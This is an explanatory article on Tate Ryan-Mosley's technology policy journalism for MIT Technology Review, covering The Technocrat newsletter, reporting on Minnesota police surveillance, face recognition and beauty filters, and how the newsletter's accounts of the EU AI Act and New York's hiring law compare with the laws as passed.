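# Tate Ryan-Mosley's technology policy reporting and The Technocrat newsletter

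## Who is Tate Ryan-Mosley, and what was The Technocrat?

Tate Ryan-Mosley covered technology and its social effects for MIT Technology Review. Their subjects included police surveillance, face recognition (software that identifies people by comparing their faces with stored images), beauty filters on social media, misinformation, and the first laws on artificial intelligence. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, they also wrote The Technocrat, the magazine's weekly email newsletter on technology policy. Legislators in Europe and the United States were working out what to do about AI, and Ryan-Mosley used the newsletter to explain their efforts to general readers.

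### From conflict data to technology policy

Most of the public record of Ryan-Mosley's career before 2019 is a one-paragraph first-person biography, *Tate Ryan-Mosley*, which MIT Technology Review posted for its events. It lists a 2012 fellowship at the Kellogg Institute for International Studies, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, where Ryan-Mosley specialised in conflict and post-war development. It also says that, before journalism, Ryan-Mosley worked as a consultant advising big companies on strategy for emerging technology, with a focus on finance. Ryan-Mosley then joined the magazine as a researcher on special newsroom projects and later became its data and audio reporter. The biography gives no date other than 2012, so the consulting could have come before or after the fellowship.

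On 26 June 2019, MIT Technology Review ran two space pieces by Ryan-Mosley, one on the Mars missions due to launch in 2020 and one, written with Erin Winick and Konstantin Kakaes, on a possible fivefold rise in the number of satellites within a decade. In an August article on American health-care costs, Ryan-Mosley argued that old people were not to blame, because the share going to each person over 65 was shrinking. Most of these stories present a number and explain it, as one would expect from a newsroom researcher becoming a data reporter.

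"We are finally getting better at predicting organized conflict", published in October 2019, is the article most closely connected to the Kellogg fellowship. Ryan-Mosley reported that new techniques had made such forecasts more useful, and the magazine applied one of them to violence in Ethiopia since the election of Abiy Ahmed, who had just won the Nobel Peace Prize. The editors filed the article under "Tech Policy", more than three years before the newsletter began. The headline is optimistic about prediction by computer. Ryan-Mosley's later work was much less optimistic in tone and focused more on what happens to people when a police force or a welfare office acts on a computer's output.

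Two pieces from early 2020 look more like Ryan-Mosley's later writing. "Five forces that will shape the future", published in February, was a numbered list of big trends, a form they used again in The Technocrat. In April, a month into the pandemic, they asked why some covid-19 test results in the United States took more than a week to come back. They attributed the delays to a messy network of laboratories, all rushing to add capacity, with problems that were large but fixable. Technology policy reporters often do this kind of work, looking for the source of delays in a system that people depend on but cannot see into.

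A staff list published on MIT Technology Review's *Our mission* page during the pandemic gives Ryan-Mosley's title as "Reporter, data and audio". At the time, Eileen Guo covered technology policy and Karen Hao covered AI. MIT Technology Review still used the data and audio title for Ryan-Mosley at an event in 2021. Ryan-Mosley then co-reported an investigation of how police in Minnesota monitored protesters and journalists, and was senior tech policy reporter by early 2023. They therefore came to the policy beat from data work and surveillance reporting, and had been writing about technology's effects on people for years before chatbots made AI policy a popular subject.

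### The year of the newsletter

The fashion can be dated fairly exactly to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became widely available. In *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov, Eno and colleagues (2024) recall it as a technology that seemed to come out of thin air. It introduced the public to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Earlier AI had mostly sorted, scored and recommended things out of sight, but senators could easily try a chatbot themselves.

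The Biden administration had already published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, which addressed unsafe systems, discrimination by algorithm and abusive uses of data. In 2023 there was more activity, and it involved more senior people. An essay in *Entries Tagged "deepfake"*, a page on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the year's two big American events: President Biden's executive order on AI, and a Washington summit at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and others. The essay calls progress on elections, at least, "painstakingly slow". The European Union was already well into negotiating the EU AI Act, its general law on AI.

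In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the statement. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, had until then been a topic for specialists, but within a few weeks it was front-page news and a subject of legislative hearings.

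Many people who studied AI's effects on society objected that talk of extinction drew attention and political effort away from the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the spread of falsehoods. Ryan-Mosley had been reporting on these harms for years, and took up the dispute in an issue of The Technocrat about RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology.

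### A Friday email

The magazine billed The Technocrat as a newsletter "about power, politics, and Silicon Valley". It was one of five weekly newsletters, each with its own writer and day. According to the magazine's entry for the 2023 Online Journalism Awards, Melissa Heikkilä covered AI on Mondays, Zeyi Yang covered China on Tuesdays, Casey Crownhart covered climate and energy on Wednesdays, Jessica Hamzelou covered health on Thursdays, and Ryan-Mosley covered technology policy on Fridays (MIT Technology Review, 2023). The five newsletters together had almost 400,000 subscribers, but the entry does not include a separate figure for The Technocrat.

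The line-up helps to explain what the newsletter covered. Heikkilä already wrote about AI as a technology on Mondays, as well as its regulation and ethics. Ryan-Mosley's Friday newsletter covered the collision of "policy, regulation and activism", in the words of the award entry, and its subjects included AI, court cases, social media rules and government surveillance.

The award entry is promotional, so it is useful mainly as evidence of what the editors were aiming for. They wanted all five newsletters to be "conversational and chatty" and to let readers form a relationship with the journalist. They compared the result to a smart friend who keeps you up to date. Unlike a news reporter, a writer in that role can say what they think and leave out the balancing quotes that an editor would require in a news story.

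The same entry dates the launch of the set to late 2022. The Technocrat seems to have joined a little later, because the essay from its first issue dates from February 2023. That essay, *How the Supreme Court may overhaul how you live online* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023), previewed *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether Google broke the US Anti-Terrorism Act when YouTube's recommendations promoted material from the Islamic State group. The Social Science Research Council's MediaWell site dates the essay Thursday 16 February, five days before the hearing, although the newsletter went out on Fridays. The dates probably differ because the magazine also published each issue's main essay on its website, usually some days after the email.

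In the debut, Ryan-Mosley also wrote that the case had the power to "completely change how we live online". In May 2023 the Supreme Court sent it back to the lower court without ruling on Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and online life went on as before. Ryan-Mosley had hedged the forecast with "may" in the headline and "has the power to" in the text. Both were fair at the time, but a reader who remembered only the dramatic prediction would have expected the wrong outcome.

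### One issue from greeting to sign-off

The email of 16 June 2023 shows how the newsletter's parts fitted together. After greeting readers with "Hello and welcome to The Technocrat!", Ryan-Mosley reports the week's news that the European Parliament had approved its draft of the EU AI Act, on the same day as a new European antitrust case against Google. In the main essay, *Five big takeaways from Europe's AI Act*, Ryan-Mosley (2023) first explains the procedure, since most American readers could not be expected to know that three European institutions each had a draft and would now have to agree on one. She then lists five numbered provisions. For each, she usually describes in a sentence or two what the draft would do, then warns who would fight it or why the matter was harder than it looked. The essay closes with Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the European Commission,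 on her fears of manipulation, mass surveillance and a society that no longer believes anything.

The second part, "What else I'm reading", has three short paragraphs about other people's journalism. One is about a Russian soldier who surrendered to a Ukrainian drone in Bakhmut, as shown in a video the *Wall Street Journal* published. Another is about Reddit communities protesting changes that threatened the outside apps they relied on. The last is about contract workers who had trained Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and who said they lost their jobs after complaining about working conditions and about safety problems with the AI. An advertisement follows, offering a Father's Day subscription to the magazine for $69 a year.

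The last section, "What I learned this week", is the closest to Ryan-Mosley's own reporting in this issue. It covers a Human Rights Watch investigation of an algorithm that Jordan used, with World Bank funding, to distribute welfare benefits. The group found that the system relied on wrong and oversimplified assumptions about poverty, and criticised the lack of transparency. Ryan-Mosley mentions the news story they wrote about the findings and adds a comment on the report that they received from Elizabeth Renieris, who wrote a book on human rights and digital technology. The email ends "As always, Tate".

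Very little in this issue was new. The European material came from a public vote, the draft text and remarks to the press, and the reading list came from other outlets. Only the message from Renieris was unavailable elsewhere. The magazine told the awards jury that it frequently used its newsletters to break scoops, but this issue has none. That doesn't make it worse, because its value lay in selection and explanation. Judging Ryan-Mosley as an investigator requires reading the longer articles.

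### Whose opinion is it?

Reporting, explanation and opinion can share a paragraph in a newsletter like this, sometimes a sentence. Most of the time the verbs keep them apart. When Ryan-Mosley writes that makers of emotion-recognition software "claim" it can tell when a student is lost, or that policing groups "say" they need live biometric identification, the assertion belongs to the makers and the police. Ryan-Mosley vouches only for the fact that they made it. ("Claim" is also the more sceptical of the two verbs, and the software makers got it.)

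The unattributed predictions and asides are Ryan-Mosley's own. Ryan-Mosley told readers not to expect clarity from Brussels soon, guessed that the rules would take about two years to come into effect, and predicted a "major legislative battle" over biometrics in public places. They also remarked that social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, is less simple than it seems, because lenders, insurers and employers in democracies do something similar. This is a good argument, made in an item about what a draft law would ban. The paragraph on the Bard contractors also combines reporting with opinion. Ryan-Mosley gives the workers' account and Google's reply that Appen, the agency that employed them, was responsible, then adds that the race to dominate generative AI will have "a human cost".

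It is harder to tell whose view some sentences express. In the Reddit item, Ryan-Mosley writes that the company perhaps regrets the power it gave its users, "according to Casey Newton's sharp assessment". The judgement is Newton's, a technology journalist, but Ryan-Mosley endorses it by calling it "sharp". The vote in the European Parliament "has been heralded" as one of the world's most important developments in AI regulation, but the newsletter doesn't specify who heralded it. The only person quoted in support is Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, who was praising her own institution's work. A news editor would probably have asked for a quote from someone outside the Parliament.

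The writing also shows signs of haste in places. The opening lines refer to "EU lawmakers" filing an antitrust "lawsuit" against Google. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had instead sent Google a formal statement of charges, a step in an administrative procedure that involves no legislators and, at that stage, no court. The mistake doesn't harm the essay, which is about something else, but such mistakes are a risk in a column written to a weekly deadline about a foreign system of government.

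Ryan-Mosley also expressed an opinion through her choice of ending. Renieris wrote that automated welfare is "the AI risk conversation that we should be focused on now". The sentence should be attributed to Renieris, not Ryan-Mosley, but Ryan-Mosley ended the issue with it and included no opposing reply. The issue came out two and a half weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction.

### How it ended

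No reliable source gives the date of the last issue or any job that Ryan-Mosley took afterwards. The closest evidence is Best of AI's *Three technology trends shaping 2024's elections*, an aggregator site's summary of a January 2024 MIT Technology Review article. According to the summary, the article ends with a personal note in which its author announces a departure from the magazine for opportunities outside journalism. The subject and timing would fit The Technocrat, but the summary is machine-written and so is weak evidence of a career change.

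By the time of its awards entry for 2025, MIT Technology Review (2025) was sending out The Debrief in The Technocrat's old Friday slot. The Debrief is a personal take on the week's technology news by Mat Honan, the editor in chief. The entry does not mention The Technocrat, but that omission alone proves little, since the entry also leaves out the China and health newsletters. The Debrief is available only to paying subscribers (Honan, *The real story behind the biggest news in tech*). It covers a wider range of subjects than The Technocrat did, from tariffs to the AI race in Silicon Valley. None of the newsletters in the 2025 entry focuses on technology policy.

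## What did the reporting on police surveillance, face recognition and beauty filters find?

Ryan-Mosley did their most ambitious investigative work before The Technocrat existed. In 2021 they wrote about police use of face recognition and about social media filters that alter faces. In 2022 Ryan-Mosley and the reporter Sam Richards published "The secret police", a series on how police in Minnesota watched protesters and journalists after a Minneapolis officer, Derek Chauvin, murdered George Floyd in May 2020. The two reporters drew on thousands of documents, many from public records requests, and more than two dozen interviews.

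### Who ran Operation Safety Net

On 17 February 2021, with Chauvin's trial a few weeks away, officials announced Operation Safety Net, a joint command that would let police respond across the region if protests turned violent. They promised to protect lawful protest. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *After Action Review* (2022) lists the agencies on the planning team, including the Minneapolis and St Paul police, the sheriffs of Hennepin and Ramsey counties, the State Patrol, the National Guard, and the transit and University of Minnesota police.

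Officials had also mentioned that federal agencies would help watch for threats. *The secret police* (Ryan-Mosley and Richards, 2022) found that this help was extensive. Four FBI agents sat on the operation's executive team, and two more sat on an intelligence team of at least 12 people. The intelligence team shared information over a Department of Homeland Security network. Customs and Border Protection sent helicopters.

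The state's own review supports this, mostly through its complaints. Most of the intelligence analysts worked at an FBI site where mobile phones worked badly and which the FBI was sometimes unwilling to open during the agreed hours. The review dates from January 2022, two months before the series began, so it was not a response to the reporting.

The plan had four phases, and the third, with the largest deployment, was meant for the end of the trial. But on 11 April 2021 an officer in the suburb of Brooklyn Center shot and killed Daunte Wright, a 20-year-old Black man, during a traffic stop. Commanders moved to phase three the next morning, eight days before the Chauvin verdict, and directed the operation at protests over Wright's killing. The State Patrol put its costs at just over $1 million, and the National Guard estimated at least $25 million.

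### What the police collected

The best evidence in the series is about police photographing journalists. On 16 April police surrounded a crowd in Brooklyn Center and sent the reporters in it to a "media checkpoint", where officers photographed their faces, press passes and identity documents before letting them go. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Law enforcement agencies photograph journalists and their IDs as they cover protests* counts at least 25 journalists who reported such treatment in Brooklyn Center over several days. The State Patrol said the pictures sped up identification. Several journalists said nobody would tell them what would happen to the images.

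Ryan-Mosley and Richards found that officers uploaded at least some of the photographs to Intrepid Response, a phone app that AT&T sells by subscription. The app shows team members and targets on a live map, and officers can use it to send pictures, drone video and messages to one another and to a command centre. A photograph taken at a checkpoint could therefore reach commanders almost at once, linked to a time and a place.

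The State Patrol refused the magazine's requests for these records, but J.D. Duggan, a photojournalist whom police had detained, obtained his own three-page file. It held pictures of his face, body and press badge, surrounded by time stamps and maps of where officers had stopped him. The file is direct proof of what the police stored, though it doesn't show how many others exist. Britt Kane, chief executive of the company behind the app, said Intrepid Response had no data sharing policies, according to a passage from the third article quoted in a MetaFilter thread, *The Secret Police* (2022).

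The reporters also obtained a watch list compiled by the Hennepin County sheriff's criminal intelligence division. It contained photographs and personal details of journalists and others who, according to a lawyer for some of the journalists, were only "exercising their constitutional rights". The State Patrol and the Minneapolis police told the magazine they did not know of the document, and the sheriff's office did not reply.

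The first article calls social media monitoring a core part of the operation but gives few details. Leaked police files that The Intercept (2020) examined show how agencies in Minnesota did it during the 2020 protests. They gathered material from private messaging groups and Slack channels, and they tracked Facebook replies to invitations to peaceful events, including a suburban candlelight vigil.

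The article's evidence on phone tracking and face recognition is thinner than its opening suggests. Ryan-Mosley and Richards begin by asserting "expansive use" of tools to track mobile phones and amass images of faces. Later they say only that participating agencies "had access to" Clearview AI's face recognition system and to cell site simulators, which imitate phone masts so that nearby phones connect to them and reveal their presence. Access doesn't establish that the agencies used these tools. The only specific case of phone tracking in the article is a warrant for Google location data on people at protests in May 2020, nine months before officials announced the operation.

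Bruce Gordon, the Department of Public Safety's communications director, told the magazine that the state's fusion center, an office that pools intelligence from many agencies, "does not own or use" face recognition. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had said in 2021 that both the fusion center and the Minneapolis police had used Clearview, including on protesters. Both statements could be true if the fusion center had stopped using Clearview by 2022. Neither statement shows that anyone ran the Brooklyn Center photographs through face recognition.

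The Free Speech Project's *Reports reveal Minneapolis police surveilled activists covertly and with racial bias* (2022) credits the magazine with finding "widespread facial recognition" aimed at protesters and journalists, which is more than the first article documents.

### Did the operation end?

After the guilty verdict on 20 April 2021, officials told the public that the operation was "ramping down". According to the state's review, the final phase ended on 26 April. In October, a spokesperson, Doug Neville, wrote to Richards that Operation Safety Net was "not an ongoing operation".

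Emails from the same month suggest otherwise. On 26 October 2021, the executive assistant to the Minneapolis police chief sent more than 30 people an agenda for a meeting of the "OSN 2.0 Executive Team". It listed the coming trial of Kim Potter, the officer who shot Wright, and "March 2022". The reporters also found that planning meetings, secured chat rooms and document sharing had continued until at least October 2021. Gordon replied that there had never been an "OSN 2.0". He said the phrase was an informal way of telling partners that planning would take place, and that the fusion center routinely shared threat assessments. He also disputed that the operation had amounted to large-scale surveillance.

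The documents prove that the agencies kept coordinating and sharing intelligence for six months after the official end, under a version of the old name, but not that officers were still collecting data on protesters in the street. The article's suggestion that the program was still running in February 2022 is an extrapolation from emails that stop in October. Gordon's answer still isn't very reassuring. A reader on the MetaFilter thread took the official position to be that the special operation had gone because its methods were now ordinary police work, which would mean there was no separate program left to shut down.

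The main official consequences came through the courts, and several predate the series. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021), a federal judge restrained the police on 16 April 2021, and the State Patrol then agreed to stop photographing journalists. Governor Tim Walz admitted that the practice "created a pretty Orwellian picture". In February 2022 the State Patrol settled with the journalists who had sued it, paying $825,000 and accepting a six-year injunction. Two years later Minneapolis paid nearly $1 million over police attacks on reporters during the Floyd protests, according to ACLU-MN, the civil liberties group that represented the reporters. The series explained what had become of the photographs, but it can't be credited with these remedies.

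In a later instalment, *Private security groups regularly sent Minnesota police misinformation about protestors* (2022), Ryan-Mosley and Richards described how property owners hired security companies as the police lost about 300 officers in two years. MIT Technology Review reported that the number of new companies applying for state licences rose from 14 in 2019 to 27 in 2021, and that their guards often ended up managing protests, though most had no training for it. Mother Jones (2025) later investigated one such firm, Conflict Resolution Group. According to a summary of the findings by Racket, a Minneapolis news site, the firm's employees compiled information on people in the Uptown district to send to police.

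### Covert accounts in Minneapolis

On 27 April 2022 the Minnesota Department of Human Rights published a 72-page report on its two-year investigation of the Minneapolis police. It found that officers had used fake social media accounts to follow and engage with Black leaders and organisations "without a public safety objective". One officer posed as a Black community member and wrote to a local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to criticise it. Another accepted an invitation to a civil rights lawyer's birthday party. The investigators found no similar use of covert accounts against white people.

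In KARE 11's *Dept. of Human Rights report looks into social media practices*, Ryan-Mosley called the findings "pretty shocking" but in line with the series. The two investigations support each other only loosely, because the state examined one police department's accounts from 2010 to 2020, before officials announced Operation Safety Net.

The city also contested this finding. Its attorneys reviewed about 15,000 pages and found no proof of systematic targeting of Black leaders, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis delays police talks with human rights officials* (2022). They asked for the state's evidence, the state refused, and the city broke off talks on reform. The people named as targets could not see the evidence either. Steven Belton, president of the Urban League Twin Cities, said the human rights commissioner had been "clear as mud" when he asked about it.

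The two sides settled in March 2023 without resolving that dispute. CBS News reported that the court-enforceable agreement requires Minneapolis police to get authorisation for covert accounts, keep what they collect and submit the accounts to regular review. This is the most concrete reform in the story, and it came from the state's investigation. That April, the NAACP (2023) sued the city over the accounts. In May 2025, Judge Magnuson (2025) dismissed a separate federal agreement on police reform at the Justice Department's request.

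In the KARE 11 interview, Ryan-Mosley also said that police surveillance was "only growing". Later reporting was consistent with this, at least in Minnesota. NPR (2026) reported allegations that the Department of Homeland Security monitored activists and labour unions there in a huge surveillance operation during the previous winter's immigration raids.

### Face recognition: two cases and a bill

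Ryan-Mosley's face recognition stories were shorter and relied more on other people's lawsuits and records requests. A face recognition program turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, then ranks the stored pictures whose numbers are closest. The right person may not be in the database, so even a confident-looking match may be a stranger.

Ryan-Mosley's "The NYPD used a controversial facial recognition tool. Here's what you need to know" (9 April 2021) is about Clearview AI, whose database consists of billions of photographs copied from the web. New York's police had played down their dealings with the company, but emails released under public records law showed that a trial began in late 2018 and that officers tried the software in real investigations. The emails are better evidence on face recognition than the Minnesota series had, because they show officers using it.

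Five days later, in "The new lawsuit that shows facial recognition is officially a civil rights issue", Ryan-Mosley reported on Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested in front of his wife and young daughters in January 2020. After someone stole watches from a shop, police ran a blurry still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. This human check could hardly correct the error, since the contractor was also just comparing a face with the video.

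The suit ended in June 2024. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly followed one. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which police used the technology to obtain arrest warrants. The settlement supports the headline's claim that this was a civil rights issue.

Attempts to limit face recognition through legislation were less successful. On 20 July 2023, in "The movement to limit face recognition tech might finally get a win", Ryan-Mosley covered a Massachusetts bill that would have required police to get a warrant for most searches and left the state police to run the searches. The bill was a compromise, since many campaigners had wanted an outright ban. The legislature ended its 2023–24 session without passing it. A companion essay in The Technocrat on 24 July,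 "How face recognition rules in the US got stuck in political gridlock", covered Congress, where bills had repeatedly stalled.

### Beauty filters

The 2021 filter stories also cover software that measures faces, but people use this software on themselves. A filter finds the face in the camera image and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edge of the jaw. It joins the points into a mesh, then stretches or shrinks parts of the mesh to enlarge the eyes or narrow the nose. It can also smooth and recolour the skin. The filter repeats this for every frame of video, so the altered face moves as the person moves.

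"Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves", published on 2 April 2021, relied mainly on Ryan-Mosley's interviews with young users and researchers. One researcher, Claire Pescott of the University of South Wales, had found that preteen boys treated filters as a joke while girls used them to look better. These interviews are good evidence of how some girls experience filters. They can't show how common the experience is, or whether filters cause unhappiness or attract girls who are already unhappy with their looks, so the article doesn't establish its headline's claim that filters are changing how girls see themselves.

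Ryan-Mosley had tried a related product a month earlier, for "I asked an AI to tell me how beautiful I am" (5 March 2021). The tool, from the Australian company Qoves, examined a photograph and listed supposed flaws. Other systems give a face a score. To build one, researchers collect photographs, ask people to rate them, and train a model to predict the average rating from the image. "SCUT-FBP5500" (2018), by Liang, Lin, Jin and colleagues, describes a widely used public collection of 5,500 Asian and white faces, with no Black faces, rated from one to five by 60 volunteers. The score from a model trained on it is misleading because it looks like a measurement of the face but is a prediction of those 60 people's taste.

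"How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism" (15 August 2021) covered prejudice in favour of lighter skin, which exists within ethnic groups as well as between them. Many filters lighten skin as a supposed improvement, which is easy to check by looking at their output. The article again relied on personal accounts and expert opinion for its further claim that filters strengthen the prejudice.

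Experiments offer some support for the worry about self-image. In "'Selfie' harm" (2018), Mills, Musto, Williams and Tiggemann randomly assigned 110 female undergraduates to post an untouched selfie, post one they could retake and retouch, or do neither. Women in both selfie groups felt more anxious and less attractive afterwards than the control group, so retouching did not protect them. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than an interview, but the effect was immediate and the women were adults. Because the harm appeared even without editing, the result points to posting selfies at least as much as to filters.

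## How did The Technocrat explain the first AI laws, and was it right?

Ryan-Mosley's investigations described how police forces and companies used software that measures people. In the summer of 2023, Ryan-Mosley used two issues of The Technocrat to explain how legislators planned to regulate such software. One covered the EU AI Act, and the other covered Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Much of what Ryan-Mosley wrote can now be compared with the laws themselves and what happened afterwards.

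### The vote in Strasbourg

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The vote did not make the Act law. The Commission drafts EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what they want to change. Negotiators from all three then meet to agree on one text, in talks called a "trilogue". The first meeting was held on the evening of the vote, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

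Ryan-Mosley's warning that the three drafts "vary a lot" was the most useful in the issue, because it meant readers should treat the Parliament's text as a starting position for negotiation.

They also introduced readers to the Act's "risk-based approach". The Act bans a few practices. It allows high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits, if the maker tests and documents the system and people can oversee it. The rules for chatbots and some other systems are lighter and mostly require disclosing that they are AI. Most other software faces no new rules. Ryan-Mosley described the bans and the high-risk category, but didn't explain that the law mostly classifies AI by its use, not its technology. For example, the same face-matching code could unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, but only the second use might fall under a ban.

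The table compares Ryan-Mosley's five takeaways with the Parliament's text (from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) and the final law (from the Council of the European Union).

| Subject | The Technocrat, June 2023 | Parliament's text | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, schools and workplaces | Same ban, plus border control | Ban in workplaces and education only, except for medical or safety reasons |
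| Real-time biometrics and predictive policing | Ban on both in public spaces | No live identification in public by anyone; no crime prediction from profiling, location or past offences | No live identification in public by police, with three exceptions; no crime prediction based solely on profiling or personality |
| Social scoring | Ban for public agencies | Ban for everyone, where the score leads to unfair treatment | Almost the same as Parliament's text |
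| Generative AI | Ban on copyrighted training material; labels on AI output | Public summary of copyrighted training data; disclosure of AI output | Public summary of training content, plus a copyright policy; labels on AI output |
| Recommendation algorithms | High-risk status | High-risk status, for very large social media platforms | Not on the high-risk list |

Ryan-Mosley's political forecasts were good. The reporter expected a fight over emotion recognition because only the Parliament's draft banned it, and the Parliament got half of what it wanted. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study, lists emotion recognition among several bans in the final Act that the Commission had not originally proposed. The ban does not cover one of Ryan-Mosley's examples, software that detects when a driver is falling asleep, because the Act's preamble treats tiredness as a physical state, not an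 emotion.

They also expected a dispute over live face recognition, and the Parliament lost most of what it had asked for. The Commission's 2021 draft banned police from identifying people live in public, with three exceptions. The Parliament had deleted the exceptions and extended the ban to everyone, but the negotiators restored the exceptions in revised form. Police may look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, respond to a threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Ryan-Mosley didn't mention that the Commission's draft already had a ban with exceptions, so readers could easily have thought the ban itself was in doubt.

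The social scoring item was out of date. Ryan-Mosley wrote that the draft would outlaw scoring "by public agencies", which was the Commission's wording from 2021. The Parliament had deleted the reference to public authorities, so its ban would also have covered companies. Ryan-Mosley had remarked on scoring by lenders, insurers and employers, but missed that the Parliament's text could have made some of it illegal.

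Ryan-Mosley reported the draft's provision on recommendation algorithms correctly and hedged with "if it passes". Negotiators later dropped the provision. Ryan-Mosley also suggested that platforms could become more liable for what their users post, but high-risk status would have brought duties such as testing and documentation without making platforms responsible for individual posts.

Surprisingly, the list omits the ban in the Parliament's text on companies building face recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the web. Clearview AI, which Ryan-Mosley had covered in 2021, built its database this way. The ban reached the final law unchanged, unlike most of the provisions on the list.

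### The copyright mistake

The most serious error is in the item on generative AI. Ryan-Mosley wrote that the draft would "ban the use of any copyrighted material" in the training data of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Parliament's text contained no such ban. Its Article 28b would have required developers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material they used for training.

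Most writing on the web is under copyright as soon as it is written, so a ban on training with copyrighted material would have made it nearly impossible to offer a model like GPT-4 in Europe. A summary of that material lets authors find out whether a company has probably used their work, and then ask for payment or sue. Reuters reported in April 2023 that some members of the Parliament had wanted a full ban but dropped it in favour of transparency. That abandoned proposal may be the source of the mistake.

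The final law requires developers to provide a summary of all training content, copyrighted or not. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a 2019 rule that lets owners opt out of having their work mined for data. The Act therefore assumes that companies may train on copyrighted work unless the owner objects, which is nearly the opposite of what the newsletter reported.

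### The Act in late 2026

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, as Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Ryan-Mosley's guess of about two years was close for the bans, which took effect in February 2025, and for the duties on developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which took effect in August 2025.

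It was much too short for the high-risk rules, which make up most of the Act. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The hiring rules are now due to apply almost four and a half years after the June 2023 issue.

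The same amending law added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The European Commission could not investigate or fine the developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes its existing compliance talks with companies as its first choice, with the formal powers in reserve. Generative AI was one of five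 items in the newsletter, and the Commission now enforces the Act most directly against the developers of the models behind it.

### New York's hiring law

New York began enforcing Local Law 144, a much smaller law than the AI Act, on 5 July 2023. Two days later, Ryan-Mosley (2023) explained it in *Why everyone is mad about New York's AI hiring law*. Government Technology, whose readers include public officials, ran a licensed reprint of the essay titled *New York AI Hiring Law Draws Fire from Many Critics*.

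An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must tell candidates in advance, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. Candidates can ask what data the tool collects about them. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, which Ryan-Mosley didn't mention.

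Civil rights groups and business groups both disliked the law, for different reasons. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the New York Civil Liberties Union and others called it "underinclusive" because of how it defines a covered tool. The law applies only where a tool's output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. Roughly, the output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or override a human conclusion. An employer whose software ranks thousands of applicants can therefore avoid the law by saying that a recruiter considers the ranking along with other factors.

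BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and IBM, argued that audits by outsiders were "not feasible" because AI auditing had no settled standards. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, also thought the standards were missing, but he called the law a fig leaf. He compared the audits to financial auditing without generally accepted accounting principles, "let alone a tax code and auditing rules".

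The comparison with financial auditing is a little unfair to the city, which did tell auditors exactly which number to calculate, but it is otherwise right. An accountant knows which records a company must hand over and what would make the accounts unacceptable. Nobody had written equivalent rules for hiring software, and in some cases the city lets an auditor use data from other employers or invented test data.

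### What the audit calculates

The number is called an impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the tool selects or moves forward, and the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate among the groups.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 400 of the men and 280 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, meaning a woman was 70% as likely as a man to be selected. If a tool only scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

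Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination, but the city did not adopt this threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, keep using the tool and still comply. The employer might still lose a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law, where the published ratio could help the person suing.

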